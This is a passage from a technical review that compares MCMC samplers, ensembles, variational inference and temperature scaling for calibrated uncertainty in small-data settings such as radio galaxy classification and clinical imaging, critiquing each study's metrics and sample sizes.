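The closest match to a clinic's situation comes from astronomy. Mohan and Scaife (2024), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification*, trained networks to distinguish two types of galaxy by their jets, which are brightest near the centre in one type and at the edges in the other. As in medicine, experts have to label the images by eye, and the largest labelled collections contain only about a thousand images. The study used 584 images for training, 145 for validation and 104 for testing, each 150 × 150 pixels. Its convolutional network had 232,444 weights, or about 400 per training image.

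Mohan and Scaife sampled all of these weights by HMC. They ran two chains of 200,000 iterations, with 50 leapfrog steps of size 0.0001 per iteration, and accepted 97.6% of the proposals. They kept every thousandth draw, which left 200 samples. Variational inference took 40 minutes on one A100 GPU. The HMC run took 170 hours on two, which is a lot of computing for one network, but a hospital could afford it.

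The trajectories were short. Each covered a simulated time of 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005. The rule that Izmailov and colleagues used would give $\pi \times 0.1/2 = 0.157$ for this study's prior standard deviation of 0.1, about 31 times as long. Thinning the chain makes up for much of this. Take a weight that the data leave free, so that its posterior is the same as its prior. One trajectory multiplies its current value by $\cos(0.005/0.1) = 0.99875$ and adds fresh randomness. After 1,000 iterations, the correlation with the starting value is

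$$0.99875^{1000} \approx 0.29$$

For such a weight, 200 stored samples are equivalent to about 110 independent ones, which is enough for a stable average. This calculation does not show whether the chains moved between separate regions of the posterior. Two chains are only a weak check on this, and Mohan and Scaife examined $\hat R$ for the last layer's weights but not for the predicted probabilities.

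### Error and calibration on the galaxies

The comparison also included a last-layer Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights of the last layer. Mohan and Scaife measured calibration with the uncertainty calibration error (UCE), given in per cent; lower values are meant to indicate better calibration. The ± values are standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Method | Test error | UCE |
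|---|---|---|
| HMC | 6.24% | 12.65 ± 0.01 |
| HMC with random rotations | 4.16% | 14.76 ± 0.95 |
| Variational inference | 3.84% | 12.32 ± 6.36 |
| Variational inference with random rotations | 3.94% | 12.77 ± 6.11 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 8.85% | 23.84 ± 3.54 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.88% | 25.75 ± 4.44 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 7.69% | 24.41 |
| Single MAP network | 5.76% | – |

The differences in test error are too small to interpret. The test set has 104 images, so each misclassified galaxy adds almost one percentage point to the error rate. The single network made six mistakes, and HMC with rotations made between four and five on average. For a test set of this size, an error rate near 6% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

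Mohan and Scaife call HMC without rotations the best calibrated method. Variational inference had a slightly lower average UCE, but it varied so much between runs that a single run could easily produce a much worse network. HMC's very small spread is not quite comparable with that of the other methods, because their runs also used different splits between training and validation images, and HMC had only two chains.

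A more serious problem is that UCE itself treats entropy as if it were a probability of error. In its usual form, it sorts the test images into bins by the entropy of the prediction, scaled from 0 to 1, and compares the average entropy in each bin with the error rate there. A two-class prediction with 90% confidence has a scaled entropy of 0.47, but its chance of being wrong should be 0.10. If the classifier is correct on 90% of such images, it is perfectly calibrated on them in the ordinary sense, yet its UCE on them is 37%.

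This allows a wide range of values for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Let $e$ be its error rate and

$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

the entropy of a prediction with error probability $e$. The UCE is lowest, at $e$, if the classifier is certain about most images and gives 50% to the rest. It is highest, at $h(e) - e$, if it gives every image the same confidence. For the deep ensemble's error rate of 7.69%, a perfectly calibrated classifier could have any UCE between about 8% and 31%. For HMC without rotations the range is about 6% to 27%. Every UCE in the table lies inside the corresponding range.

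An overconfident classifier can even get a lower UCE than a well-calibrated one. A classifier that is right 96% of the time but always gives 99.6% confidence has an entropy of about 0.04, the same as its error rate, so its UCE is close to zero. If it correctly gave 96% confidence, its UCE would be 20%. The galaxy results therefore don't establish that HMC was better calibrated than the deep ensemble or dropout, because its lower UCE could also come from more confident predictions. An ECE and an NLL from the same 200 samples would help settle this, although an ECE from 104 images would be noisy.

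The comparison doesn't include a UCE for the single network, so the study also doesn't show whether averaging improved UCE. Mohan and Scaife calculated UCE from the central 64% of the predictions for most methods but from all the predictions for the ensemble, so the ensemble's UCE is less comparable with the others.

### Rotations and cold posteriors

Random rotations lowered HMC's error from 6.24% to 4.16% and raised its UCE from 12.65 to 14.76. Mohan and Scaife see this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but the change in error is only about two test images, so the evidence for a trade-off is weak. If the rotations changed during sampling, HMC also had no fixed energy to conserve, and its samples would not come from a well-defined posterior.

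On the radio galaxies, variational inference needed a cold posterior but HMC did not. Mohan and Scaife used a temperature of 0.01 for variational inference, whether or not they rotated the images. They say that this contradicts Izmailov and colleagues, who attribute the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation. The disagreement concerns only variational inference, because HMC worked well without cooling in both studies. Cheng and colleagues later found, consistent with Mohan and Scaife's result, that variational inference benefits from cooling even without augmentation. In both of these variational inference results, the effect probably comes from a poor approximation to the posterior rather than from the posterior itself.

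The galaxy experiment is also a small test of the idea that curated labels cause the cold posterior effect. Mohan and Scaife trained only on galaxies that people had classified with confidence, much as a medical dataset might exclude cases that doctors found ambiguous. If curation caused the effect, the posterior should have needed cooling, but with HMC it didn't.

### Images from another telescope

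Switching telescopes changes galaxy images in much the same way that switching scanners changes medical images. Mohan and Scaife tested their networks on 117 galaxies of the same two types from MIGHTEE, a survey by a different telescope. They also tested them on 104 optical images of galaxies, which look entirely different from radio images and don't fit either class.

For each image they calculated an energy score from the network's raw outputs $f_k(x)$, averaged over the sampled weights:

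$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

A high score should indicate an unfamiliar image. HMC and variational inference separated the optical images from the familiar ones well, while the scores overlapped heavily for dropout, the deep ensemble and the last-layer method. Only HMC clearly separated the MIGHTEE galaxies from the training survey's galaxies.

This is HMC's best result in the study, and it is compatible with HMC's poor accuracy on corrupted photographs because detection and classification are separate tasks. But the evidence on the galaxies is only a set of histograms for one selected model per method, with no detection score or error bars. Experts have labelled all 117 MIGHTEE galaxies, so the study could also have measured accuracy and calibration on them. As it stands, the study shows that HMC can recognise a galaxy from another telescope, but not whether it gives sensible probabilities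 for the galaxy's type.

### Brain and muscle signals

Small networks and small datasets are also common in research on biosignals, such as electrical recordings from the brain, heart and muscles. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* covers 53 papers and counts only one MCMC study among them, the study of imagined movements by Chetkin and colleagues mentioned earlier. That study's mixed result suggests that any advantage of MCMC over an ensemble depends on the network. Its sampler used mini-batches, so it does not test full HMC.

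The count of one is slightly too low, because the review later describes a second study that used the same kind of sampler. Zhang and colleagues predicted knee torque from muscle signals, and their predictions and uncertainty estimates were comparable to those of a Gaussian process, an older Bayesian method that needs no neural network. Neither study gives a strong reason to prefer MCMC, although the review recommends more work on it for small datasets. The review also recommends an ordinary network as a baseline, since a single network's class probabilities already estimate uncertainty.

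The review suggests that waiting hours or even days for a diagnosis could be worthwhile if the uncertainty estimates were better. A classifier like the one for galaxies wouldn't make patients wait that long, because after the week of sampling, each new image needs only 200 passes through a small network. But in CT reconstruction, every scan has its own posterior, so HMC has to start again for each patient.

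## Recent samplers: accuracy and calibration measured side by side

A week of computing is manageable for one galaxy classifier, but few clinics would want to repeat it after every change to the network or the prior. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 propose faster samplers and measure both the accuracy of the sampled networks and the quality of their probabilities. None of them uses medical images. Their main image benchmarks have about 45,000 training images or more, and the only smaller datasets are a set of 1,000 handwritten digits and several small tables of numbers. The evidence is therefore indirect for a clinic with 300 scans, but it helps answer whether a sampler that improves accuracy also improves calibration.

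### An acceptance test on mini-batches

The earlier method AMAGOLD restored the acceptance test that SGHMC omits, applying it to the full training set after a series of mini-batch steps. *Reliable uncertainty estimates in deep learning with efficient Metropolis-Hastings algorithms* (Schmal and Mäder, 2026) reports that, on neural networks, AMAGOLD accepted fewer than 10% of proposals at useful step sizes. Much smaller steps raised the acceptance rate, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 83.7%, about 3 points lower than with the same updates and no acceptance test.

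Their own method, generalized SGHMC (GSGHMC), tests every single step using mini-batches alone. It starts with weights $w$ and an energy estimate $\tilde U_B(w)$ from mini-batch $B$, scaled up to the size of the training set. It then updates the weights to $w'$, draws a second mini-batch $B'$, and accepts the step with probability $\min(1, r)$, where

$$\log r = \tilde U_B(w) - \tilde U_{B'}(w') + K(v_1) - K(v_2)$$

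Here $K$ is the kinetic energy, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the momenta before and after the gradient updates. The updates follow a symmetric order, so the chain could make each move in reverse. The usual SGHMC update is not reversible in this way, so a correct acceptance test would reject all its steps.

Using mini-batches in the test changes the distribution that the chain samples. With the same prior term in every $\tilde U_B$, the chain's long-run distribution is

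$$\tilde p(w) \propto \text{average over all } B \text{ of } \exp\bigl(-\tilde U_B(w)\bigr)$$

which differs from the posterior because the average of several exponentials is not the exponential of their average. In the first section's example with three malignant scans and one benign, the exact posterior average is 62%. With mini-batches of two scans, $\tilde p$ gives 67%, and a longer chain would not bring it closer to 62%. Schmal and Mäder call the method unbiased in one place, but their abstract correctly mentions a small bias.

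On real datasets, the noise in the acceptance test may matter more. A mini-batch of 400 CIFAR-10 images is used to estimate the energy over all 47,500. If the losses of individual images have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 400 images has a standard deviation of 0.025, and the energy estimate has a standard deviation of about $47{,}500 \times 0.025 \approx 1{,}190$. An energy difference of 5 is enough to make acceptance almost certain or almost impossible, so the outcome would depend mostly on which images happened to be in the two batches. GSGHMC accepted about half its steps, as it would if acceptance were random, and Schmal and Mäder found no relation between acceptance rate and performance.

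Removing the acceptance test from GSGHMC made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the sampler reached 86.9% accuracy and an ECE of 1.7% without the test, compared with 86.8% and 1.5% with it. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes, the accuracies were equal and the ECEs were 1.0% and 1.1%.

### An ensemble built from long trajectories

The second method, the Hamiltonian trajectory ensemble (HTE), imitates the long trajectories of full-batch HMC. It works as follows:

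1. Draw a new random momentum.
2. Take up to a thousand mini-batch steps with friction and no added noise, which amounts to ordinary training with momentum.
3. Compare the total energy on the full training set before and after, and accept or reject the end point by HMC's rule.
4. Save the weights if accepted, or return to the previous ones, and start again.

HTE does not converge to the true posterior, however long it runs. Its trajectories follow mini-batch gradients, and friction makes them irreversible, so HMC's acceptance rule no longer corrects the errors. Schmal and Mäder classify HTE as an ensemble method rather than Bayesian inference. Its advantage over a deep ensemble is that each new network starts from the last one instead of being trained from scratch.

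### The most accurate method was not the best calibrated

Schmal and Mäder compared these methods with plain SGHMC and with a cyclical sampler, which, like the one in the cardiac study, repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. For CIFAR-10, they used a small residual network with about 300,000 weights. The EMNIST network was of similar size and was trained on 107,160 images. The table gives averages over five runs. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

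| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | Epochs | EMNIST accuracy | ECE | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 86.4% | 5.8% | 100 | 85.6% | 2.0% | 100 |
| Variational inference | 87.0% | 2.1% | 500 | 87.4% | 2.0% | 500 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.9% | 2.3% | 3,200 | 88.9% | 1.1% | 3,200 |
| SGHMC | 86.8% | 1.5% | 10,000 | 90.0% | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| GSGHMC | 86.8% | 1.4% | 10,000 | 89.5% | 0.8% | 5,000 |
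| Cyclical sampler | 92.0% | 4.7% | 10,000 | 90.1% | 3.3% | 5,000 |
| HTE | 92.2% | 2.3% | 2,000 | 90.0% | 0.9% | 5,400 |

On CIFAR-10, GSGHMC was the best calibrated method but hardly more accurate than a single network. HTE was nearly 6 points more accurate than the single network, but its ECE only matched the deep ensemble's. The cyclical sampler was almost as accurate as HTE, but its ECE was twice HTE's and not much lower than the single network's. On EMNIST, the cyclical sampler had the highest average accuracy but a worse ECE than the single network.

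In most tests that varied only the step size, the value that gave a sampler its best accuracy also gave it its best ECE. This value was often just below the point at which the simulation became unstable. So a user can reasonably tune a sampler's step size for accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between samplers.

A low ECE is not a sufficient guide either. In a separate comparison of six sampler variants on CIFAR-10, GSGHMC tied for the best ECE but had the worst NLL, while HTE had the worst ECE but the best NLL. NLL also reflects accuracy, and HTE would make about 78 mistakes per 1,000 images, compared with about 132 for GSGHMC. I would therefore choose HTE for most purposes despite its slightly higher ECE. Temperature scaling might also lower HTE's ECE, but Schmal and Mäder did not test it.

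CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, enough to distinguish an ECE of 1.4% from one of 2.3% over several runs. A clinic with 100 test images could not tell such a difference from sampling noise.

The computation, by contrast, would be manageable. Ten thousand epochs on 300 scans process 3 million images, as many as 63 epochs on CIFAR-10. If the scans were as small as CIFAR-10 images, this would take less computing than the single CIFAR-10 network. But with 300 scans and batches of 400, an epoch is only one step, compared with 119 on CIFAR-10, so the chain might need many more epochs to move as far.

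The out-of-distribution test favoured HTE. Schmal and Mäder tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers and the EMNIST networks on pictures of clothing, and HTE's predictions had the highest entropy, meaning they were the least certain. However, they plotted entropy only for these unfamiliar images. A classifier that gave every class the same probability for every image would do best on this test, so a fair assessment also needs the entropy on familiar images.

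### A population of weighted networks

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) moves a whole population of networks towards the posterior instead of following one chain. In the standard version, the population starts as draws from the prior, and the data enter gradually through a series of distributions

$$p_j(w) \propto p(D \mid w)^{\lambda_j}\,p(w), \qquad 0 = \lambda_0 < \lambda_1 < \dots < \lambda_J = 1$$

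At each stage, the sampler first multiplies every network's importance weight by $p(D \mid w)^{\lambda_j - \lambda_{j-1}}$, so networks that fit the data better count for more. (Importance weights are separate from the weights inside a network.) If a few networks hold most of the total importance weight, the sampler resamples the population, copying networks with high importance weights and dropping those with low ones. It then moves each network by a few MCMC steps so the copies differ again.

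The effective sample size determines when to resample. For normalised importance weights $a_1, \dots, a_J$ it is $1/\sum_j a_j^2$. Four networks with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are equivalent to 3.3 equally weighted ones, but with weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 they are equivalent to only 1.2. The usual rule is to resample once the effective sample size drops below half the number of networks.

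*Humble your Overconfident Networks* (Millard, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts SMC to start from pretrained networks instead of the prior, which would suit a hospital that already has a working classifier. The method moves each network by simplified SGHMC steps that omit friction, added noise and the acceptance test, and averages the networks saved in the second half of the run.

They also raised the likelihood to the power $1/T$, with $T$ equal to the number of training images, so that a single network would not get virtually all the importance weight. For example, if two networks have average losses of 0.30 and 0.35 on 45,000 training images, the better one is $e^{0.05 \times 45{,}000} = e^{2250}$ times as probable at $T = 1$. At $T = 45{,}000$ the ratio is $e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$, and both networks count almost equally.

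This is a hot posterior, although Millard and colleagues call it cold. Its high temperature flattens the distribution until 45,000 images together count as much as one. A sampler that fully explored this distribution would move far from any useful network. The validation loss began to rise when the sampler ran too long, so they stopped it by hand. The results therefore probably describe networks near the pretrained one, not the posterior, whether tempered or untempered.

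| Data and method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 90.7% | 0.429 | 0.066 |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble of 5 | 93.7% | 0.254 | 0.054 |
| CIFAR-10, SMC | 91.2% | 0.309 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-100, single network | 71.6% | 1.767 | 0.195 |
| CIFAR-100, deep ensemble of 5 | 76.3% | 1.169 | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-100, SMC | 71.3% | 1.212 | 0.100 |

Both datasets had 45,000 training images. SMC had the best ECE on both, while the deep ensemble was clearly more accurate and had the better NLL. On CIFAR-100, SMC almost halved the single network's ECE without improving its accuracy.

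Millard and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal computation. On CIFAR-10, SMC trained ten networks for 50 passes each through the data. If all ten started from one pretrained network, which took 200 passes, SMC used about 700 passes in total, compared with 1,000 for the ensemble. SMC also had to compute the loss on the full training set for every network after each pass, and its final prediction averaged 250 networks instead of five.

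Millard and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them without retraining on STL-10, a set of photographs from another source. SMC was the best calibrated of the three methods but the least accurate. Its ECE was 0.075 and its accuracy 71.1%, compared with 0.239 and 71.8% for the single network and 0.208 and 73.7% for the deep ensemble. In out-of-distribution detection, SMC had a higher area under the ROC curve than the ensemble on all four sets of unfamiliar images, for example 0.904 against 0.888 on CIFAR-100.

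These are large improvements in calibration, but averaging may not be the main cause. When sampling began, the training loss rose while the validation loss stayed level, which Millard and colleagues interpret as the networks unlearning their overfitting. A single network changed in this way might be much better calibrated even without averaging, and temperature scaling might have a similar effect, but the comparison included neither. A version with $T = 1$, which is much closer to real posterior sampling, did worse than the single network on CIFAR-10 in accuracy, NLL and ECE (0.070). On CIFAR-100, its ECE of 0.136 was better than the single network's, but its accuracy was 4 points lower.

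### Between a point estimate and the posterior

Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, also start from a trained network but change the prior instead of the temperature. Write $w_{\text{MAP}}$ for the trained weights and $v$ for the variance of the original prior. For a chosen number $s$ below one half, their method samples from

$$p_s(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\;\mathcal N(w;\, w_{\text{MAP}},\, s v I)$$

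As $s$ approaches 0, the method reduces to the trained network. At $s = 1$, it uses the original zero-centred prior and samples the ordinary posterior. For small $s$, it uses the data twice, to find $w_{\text{MAP}}$ and again in the likelihood, so the result is not the posterior of any prior chosen before seeing the data.

In the one-weight example, MAP gave the unusual scan with $x = 3$ an 82% probability of malignancy, while averaging over the full posterior gave 72%. With $s = 0.1$, the new distribution gives about 81%, so most of the caution added by averaging is lost.

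A long chain is hard to split between processors, so Liang and colleagues save time by running many short chains, or several SMC populations, in parallel. Short runs fail badly on the full posterior because they end before reaching good weights, but runs that start near $w_{\text{MAP}}$ sample good networks from the beginning.

In one test, they trained a small convolutional network with 6,320 weights on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from 0 to 7, a realistic size for a clinical training set, and used 200 more for early stopping. All methods in the table except long HMC ran for 160 to 178 epochs, so they took about the same time. However, the methods with 80 networks used eight times as many processors as those with ten.

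| Method | Networks | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 92.3% | 0.253 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 10 | 92.4% | 0.246 | 0.115 |
| Deep ensemble | 80 | 92.5% | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| Short HMC, full posterior | 10 | 78.4% | 1.273 | 0.580 |
| Short HMC, $s = 0.1$ | 10 | 93.0% | 0.233 | 0.107 |
| Short HMC, $s = 0.1$ | 80 | 93.1% | 0.231 | 0.107 |
| SMC, $s = 0.1$ | 10 | 92.2% | 0.267 | 0.119 |
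| SMC, $s = 0.1$ | 80 | 93.3% | 0.226 | 0.103 |
| Long HMC, full posterior | many | 95.1% | 0.188 | 0.083 |

With ten networks each, short HMC near the trained network was slightly better than a deep ensemble on every score, while SMC was slightly worse. HMC on the full posterior was clearly the best. It ran for 1.8 million epochs, but each covered only 1,000 tiny images. Its performance is one of the most encouraging results for MCMC on a small image dataset, and it contrasts with the fully connected network of Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, for which HMC and MAP were equally accurate with 1,000 digits. The convolutional design may explain the difference, since it leaves fewer weights unconstrained.

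Long HMC made 37% fewer mistakes than the single network, and its Brier score was 28% lower and its NLL 26% lower. Higher accuracy alone could account for Brier score and NLL improvements of that size, and Liang and colleagues report no ECE for the digits, so these results are not clear evidence of better calibration.

They do report ECE for CIFAR-10, with a training set of 50,000 images. They extracted features with a network pretrained on other photographs and sampled only a linear layer on top. At 200 epochs per method, the ECE was 0.025 for the single network, 0.018 for a deep ensemble of ten, and 0.007 for ten short HMC chains with $s = 0.05$. Calibration improved while accuracy stayed nearly the same, at 90.4%, 90.8% and 90.7% respectively.

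The result depends on $s$, however. With $s = 0.2$, the ten chains had an ECE of 0.025, no better than the single network's. Choosing $s$ on validation data is a form of recalibration, like choosing a temperature. The deep ensemble is also a weak baseline here, because a linear classifier with weight decay has only one best set of weights. Training therefore moves all the members toward the same solution, and their predictions differ little.

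Liang and colleagues tested unfamiliar inputs with a second classifier, which used the confidence of the first classifier's predictions and the disagreement among them to predict whether the first classifier was wrong. For the digits, the unfamiliar inputs were 8s and 9s, digits with added noise, and pure noise, all of which counted as errors. The area under the ROC curve was 0.828 for the single network, 0.855 for the deep ensemble and 0.885 for ten short HMC chains with $s = 0.1$. But the second classifier had trained on 2,000 unfamiliar images of the same kinds, and a hospital can't collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar image in advance.

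### Microcanonical Langevin ensembles

The microcanonical Langevin sampler moves through the space of weights at constant speed and changes only its direction. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that gives the current direction, and $d$ the number of weights. The movement follows

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\left(\frac{\nabla \log p(w \mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dB\right)$$

The gradient turns the path towards more probable weights, and the random term $dB$, with strength $\eta$, keeps the path from becoming too regular. The factor $(I - uu^\top)$ removes any component that would change the speed. If the sampler is moving in direction $(1, 0)$ and the gradient is $(3, 4)$, only $(0, 4)$ remains, and the path turns.

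*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) introduces MILE, which starts one microcanonical Langevin chain from each member of a deep ensemble, usually twelve in total. Each chain takes 50,000 steps to warm up and tune itself, then 10,000 to collect samples, and keeps 100 or 1,000 of them. The tuning shrinks the step size until the energy errors are small, but some bias remains because there is no acceptance test.

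Each MILE step computes two gradients on the full training set, so every chain takes exactly 120,000 gradients. The No-U-Turn sampler from the CT study often needed about nine times as many in the same setting. On 17,379 bicycle rental records, training the deep ensemble took 5.7 minutes. MILE added 5.4 minutes to that, and the No-U-Turn sampler added 48 minutes. MILE typically took about twice as long as the deep ensemble alone, so the two used similar but not equal amounts of computation.

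Sommer and colleagues measured calibration on six regression datasets, training on about 70% of each. They used intervals that should contain 50%, 75%, 90% and 95% of the true values, and took the root-mean-square difference between these target percentages and the actual ones. Prediction error is the root-mean-square error, and lower is better in every column.

| Dataset | Examples | Error, ensemble | Error, MILE | Calibration gap, ensemble | Gap, No-U-Turn | Gap, MILE |
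|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.253 | 0.188 | 0.133 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.120 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.032 | 0.061 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 0.304 | 0.250 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 0.309 | 0.206 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Bicycle rental | 17,379 | 0.251 | 0.236 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 0.742 | 0.702 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.057 |

MILE predicted more accurately than the deep ensemble on all six datasets but was better calibrated on only three. On Airfoil, its error was a third lower than the ensemble's, but its calibration gap was slightly larger, by an amount within the noise. MILE also predicted more accurately than the No-U-Turn sampler on every dataset, but its calibration gap was smaller only on Yacht.

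The two smallest datasets had the largest improvements over the ensemble, which fits the expectation that Bayesian methods help most when data are scarce. But the Yacht test set, a fifth of the data, has only about 62 cases, and Sommer and colleagues used three random splits, so the size of the improvement on Yacht is uncertain.

For images, Sommer and colleagues report accuracy and log-likelihood but no ECE or out-of-distribution test. On the 60,000 digits of MNIST, a very small convolutional network reached 95.6% accuracy with a deep ensemble and 97.0% with MILE, and NLL fell from 0.179 to 0.129. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy for a network with 61,706 weights rose from 91.8% to 92.5%, and NLL fell slightly, from 0.227 to 0.216. As with the 1,000 digits, better accuracy could explain most of the improvement in NLL. On the tabular datasets where they examined convergence,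 the diagnostics within each chain stayed well above 1.1, so even these fast, long chains had not fully explored the regions around them.

### How many samples calibration needs

Every saved network has to process every new image, so a clinic would want to keep as few as possible. Schmal and Mäder started with up to 1,000 networks and removed them one at a time, as long as a chosen score got no worse. They could discard more than half without losing accuracy, but had to keep almost all of them to avoid worsening ECE.

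This is partly because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest average probability. If the average for a lesion shifts from 70% malignant to 64%, the diagnosis stays the same but the confidence changes. The removal rule is also in effect stricter for ECE, because almost every removal alters ECE a little, while accuracy changes only when an image's predicted class changes. A rule that tolerated an increase in ECE of 0.1 points might have allowed many more removals, so the experiment doesn't prove that calibration needs hundreds of networks.

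The Brier score gives a more useful estimate. For two classes, let $q$ be the probability of malignancy from one randomly drawn network, $\bar q$ its average over the whole distribution, and $t$ the true label, 0 or 1. With $M$ independent networks, the expected squared error is

$$E\left[\left(t - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m\right)^2\right] = (t - \bar q)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{M}$$

The second term is the extra error from using too few networks. If $q$ has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this term is 0.008 for five networks, 0.001 for 40 and 0.00004 for 1,000. A few dozen independent networks therefore give nearly all the benefit. For networks from one chain, $M$ is the effective sample size.

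Millard and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10. The NLL fell from 0.344 with 5 saved networks to 0.326 with 10 and 0.313 with 20 or 30, while the ECE fell from 0.054 to 0.052 and then 0.051. Using all 250 networks gave an NLL of 0.309 and an ECE of 0.050.

Averaging more networks can worsen ECE. When Liang and colleagues increased the number of short HMC chains from 10 to 80 on CIFAR-10 with $s = 0.1$, the NLL improved from 0.282 to 0.270, but the ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.015. The ECE probably rose because the averaged predictions were already underconfident and the additional networks lowered their confidence further.

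## Cheaper methods on medical images: dropout, variational inference and recalibration

Even the fastest of these samplers requires saving dozens of networks and running every new image through each one. Temperature scaling adds one number to a network the clinic already has, while Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference need only one training run. If any of these three methods gives equally trustworthy probabilities, a clinic has little reason to run a Markov chain. Researchers have also tested them on medical images far more often than MCMC. None of the medical studies below used MCMC, even those with "Bayesian" in the title, so they provide a baseline for MCMC but don't measure its performance.

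### Temperature scaling

A classifier first computes a raw output, or logit, $z_k$ for each class $k$. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a skin lesion has logits of 4 for mole, 2 for melanoma and 1 for keratosis, a harmless growth.

| $T$ | Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis |
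|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes which is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. The user chooses $T$ by minimising the NLL on labelled images that the network did not train on, keeping the weights fixed.

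This guarantee covers a single network. Albzour and Lam (2026) point out in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* that scaling several networks separately before averaging their predictions can change the result. If three networks give probabilities of malignancy of 95%, 30% and 22%, the average is 49% and the diagnosis is benign. Scaling each network with $T = 2$ changes the probabilities to 81%, 40% and 35%, which raises the average to 52% and changes the diagnosis to malignant. Scaling the averaged prediction instead avoids the problem.

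### What the temperature costs in labels

Albzour and Lam set aside 15% of the training images in each cross-validation fold to fit the temperature. With 200 images and five folds, a clinic would have 160 training images per fold, leaving 136 to train the network after 24 were used to fit the temperature.

Twenty-four labels give only a rough correction. The first section's two-class network is always 97% confident but right 85% of the time, and its ideal temperature is 2. It makes 3.6 mistakes in 24 images on average. If it makes two in a particular set, the best-fitting temperature is 1.45 and the corrected confidence is 92%. If it makes five, the temperature is 2.60 and the confidence is 79%. The correction typically leaves an error of about 6 points, compared with 12 points before scaling. The network also has a 2% chance of making no mistakes, in which case the NLL keeps falling as $T$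 approaches zero and the "corrected" confidence approaches 100%. Albzour and Lam prevent this by keeping $T$ between 0.25 and 5.

Reitani's cross-validation on the CT volumes wastes fewer labels because every training patient helps to fit the temperature. MCMC also requires setting labels aside if the user tunes the prior or the posterior temperature on held-out patients.

### A new scanner or hospital

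A temperature fitted at one hospital may not suit another. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained simple classifiers on features from 15 pretrained networks to identify white blood cells. The average ECE was 0.004 on images from the original collection, but 0.35 on three other collections made with different equipment. A temperature fitted on the original collection lowered the latter only to 0.32. The classifiers were already well calibrated on the original collection, so the best temperature was close to 1 and changed almost nothing. A temperature fitted with labels from the new collection lowered the ECE to 0.07, but a clinic would have to supply those labels.

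Fitting a temperature on data pooled from several hospitals may not calibrate the model for each hospital. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) reports that a temperature fitted on pooled data left probabilities miscalibrated on an individual source from the pool.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, using 191,027 chest X-rays from one hospital system. They fitted the temperatures on 202 more and tested the recalibrated networks on about 1,800 X-rays from another system. Recalibration changed the ECE by no more than 0.006 for either network on either condition, and in the worst case the ECE remained at 0.181.

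Zhang and colleagues emphasise that scaling raised the average confidence of wrong predictions in all four cases, for instance from 72% to 76%. But all the fitted temperatures were below 1, so scaling raised the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong, and would have done so at the first hospital too. The rise is therefore not separate evidence that the correction failed to transfer. The stronger evidence is that the ECE did not improve.

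MCMC has no obvious advantage on scans from a different hospital, because a posterior based on one hospital's scans contains no information about another's scanner. HMC was much worse calibrated than a deep ensemble on heavily corrupted photographs.

### "Bayesian" networks without MCMC

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of Bayesian methods, left out MCMC because of the computation it needs. Variational inference and similar methods only approximate the posterior, so their results are not evidence for or against MCMC.

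According to work cited by Xu and colleagues, variational networks are overconfident on unfamiliar images because of the approximation, not because of Bayesian inference itself. The approximation can also improve accuracy, as it did on noisy digits, where variational inference outperformed HMC.

In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks in Medical Imaging Classification*, Bargagna, De Santi and colleagues (2023) studied a situation close to a small clinic's. They used PET scans from 47 patients to distinguish two forms of cardiac amyloidosis, in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart, from other heart conditions. They trained their networks on 717 image slices and tested them on 210 slices from nine other patients. Their main Bayesian network used the variational method of Blundell and colleagues.

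| Network | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 77.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, half the units off | 90.1% | 77.3% |
| Variational inference | 83.8% | 78.3% |

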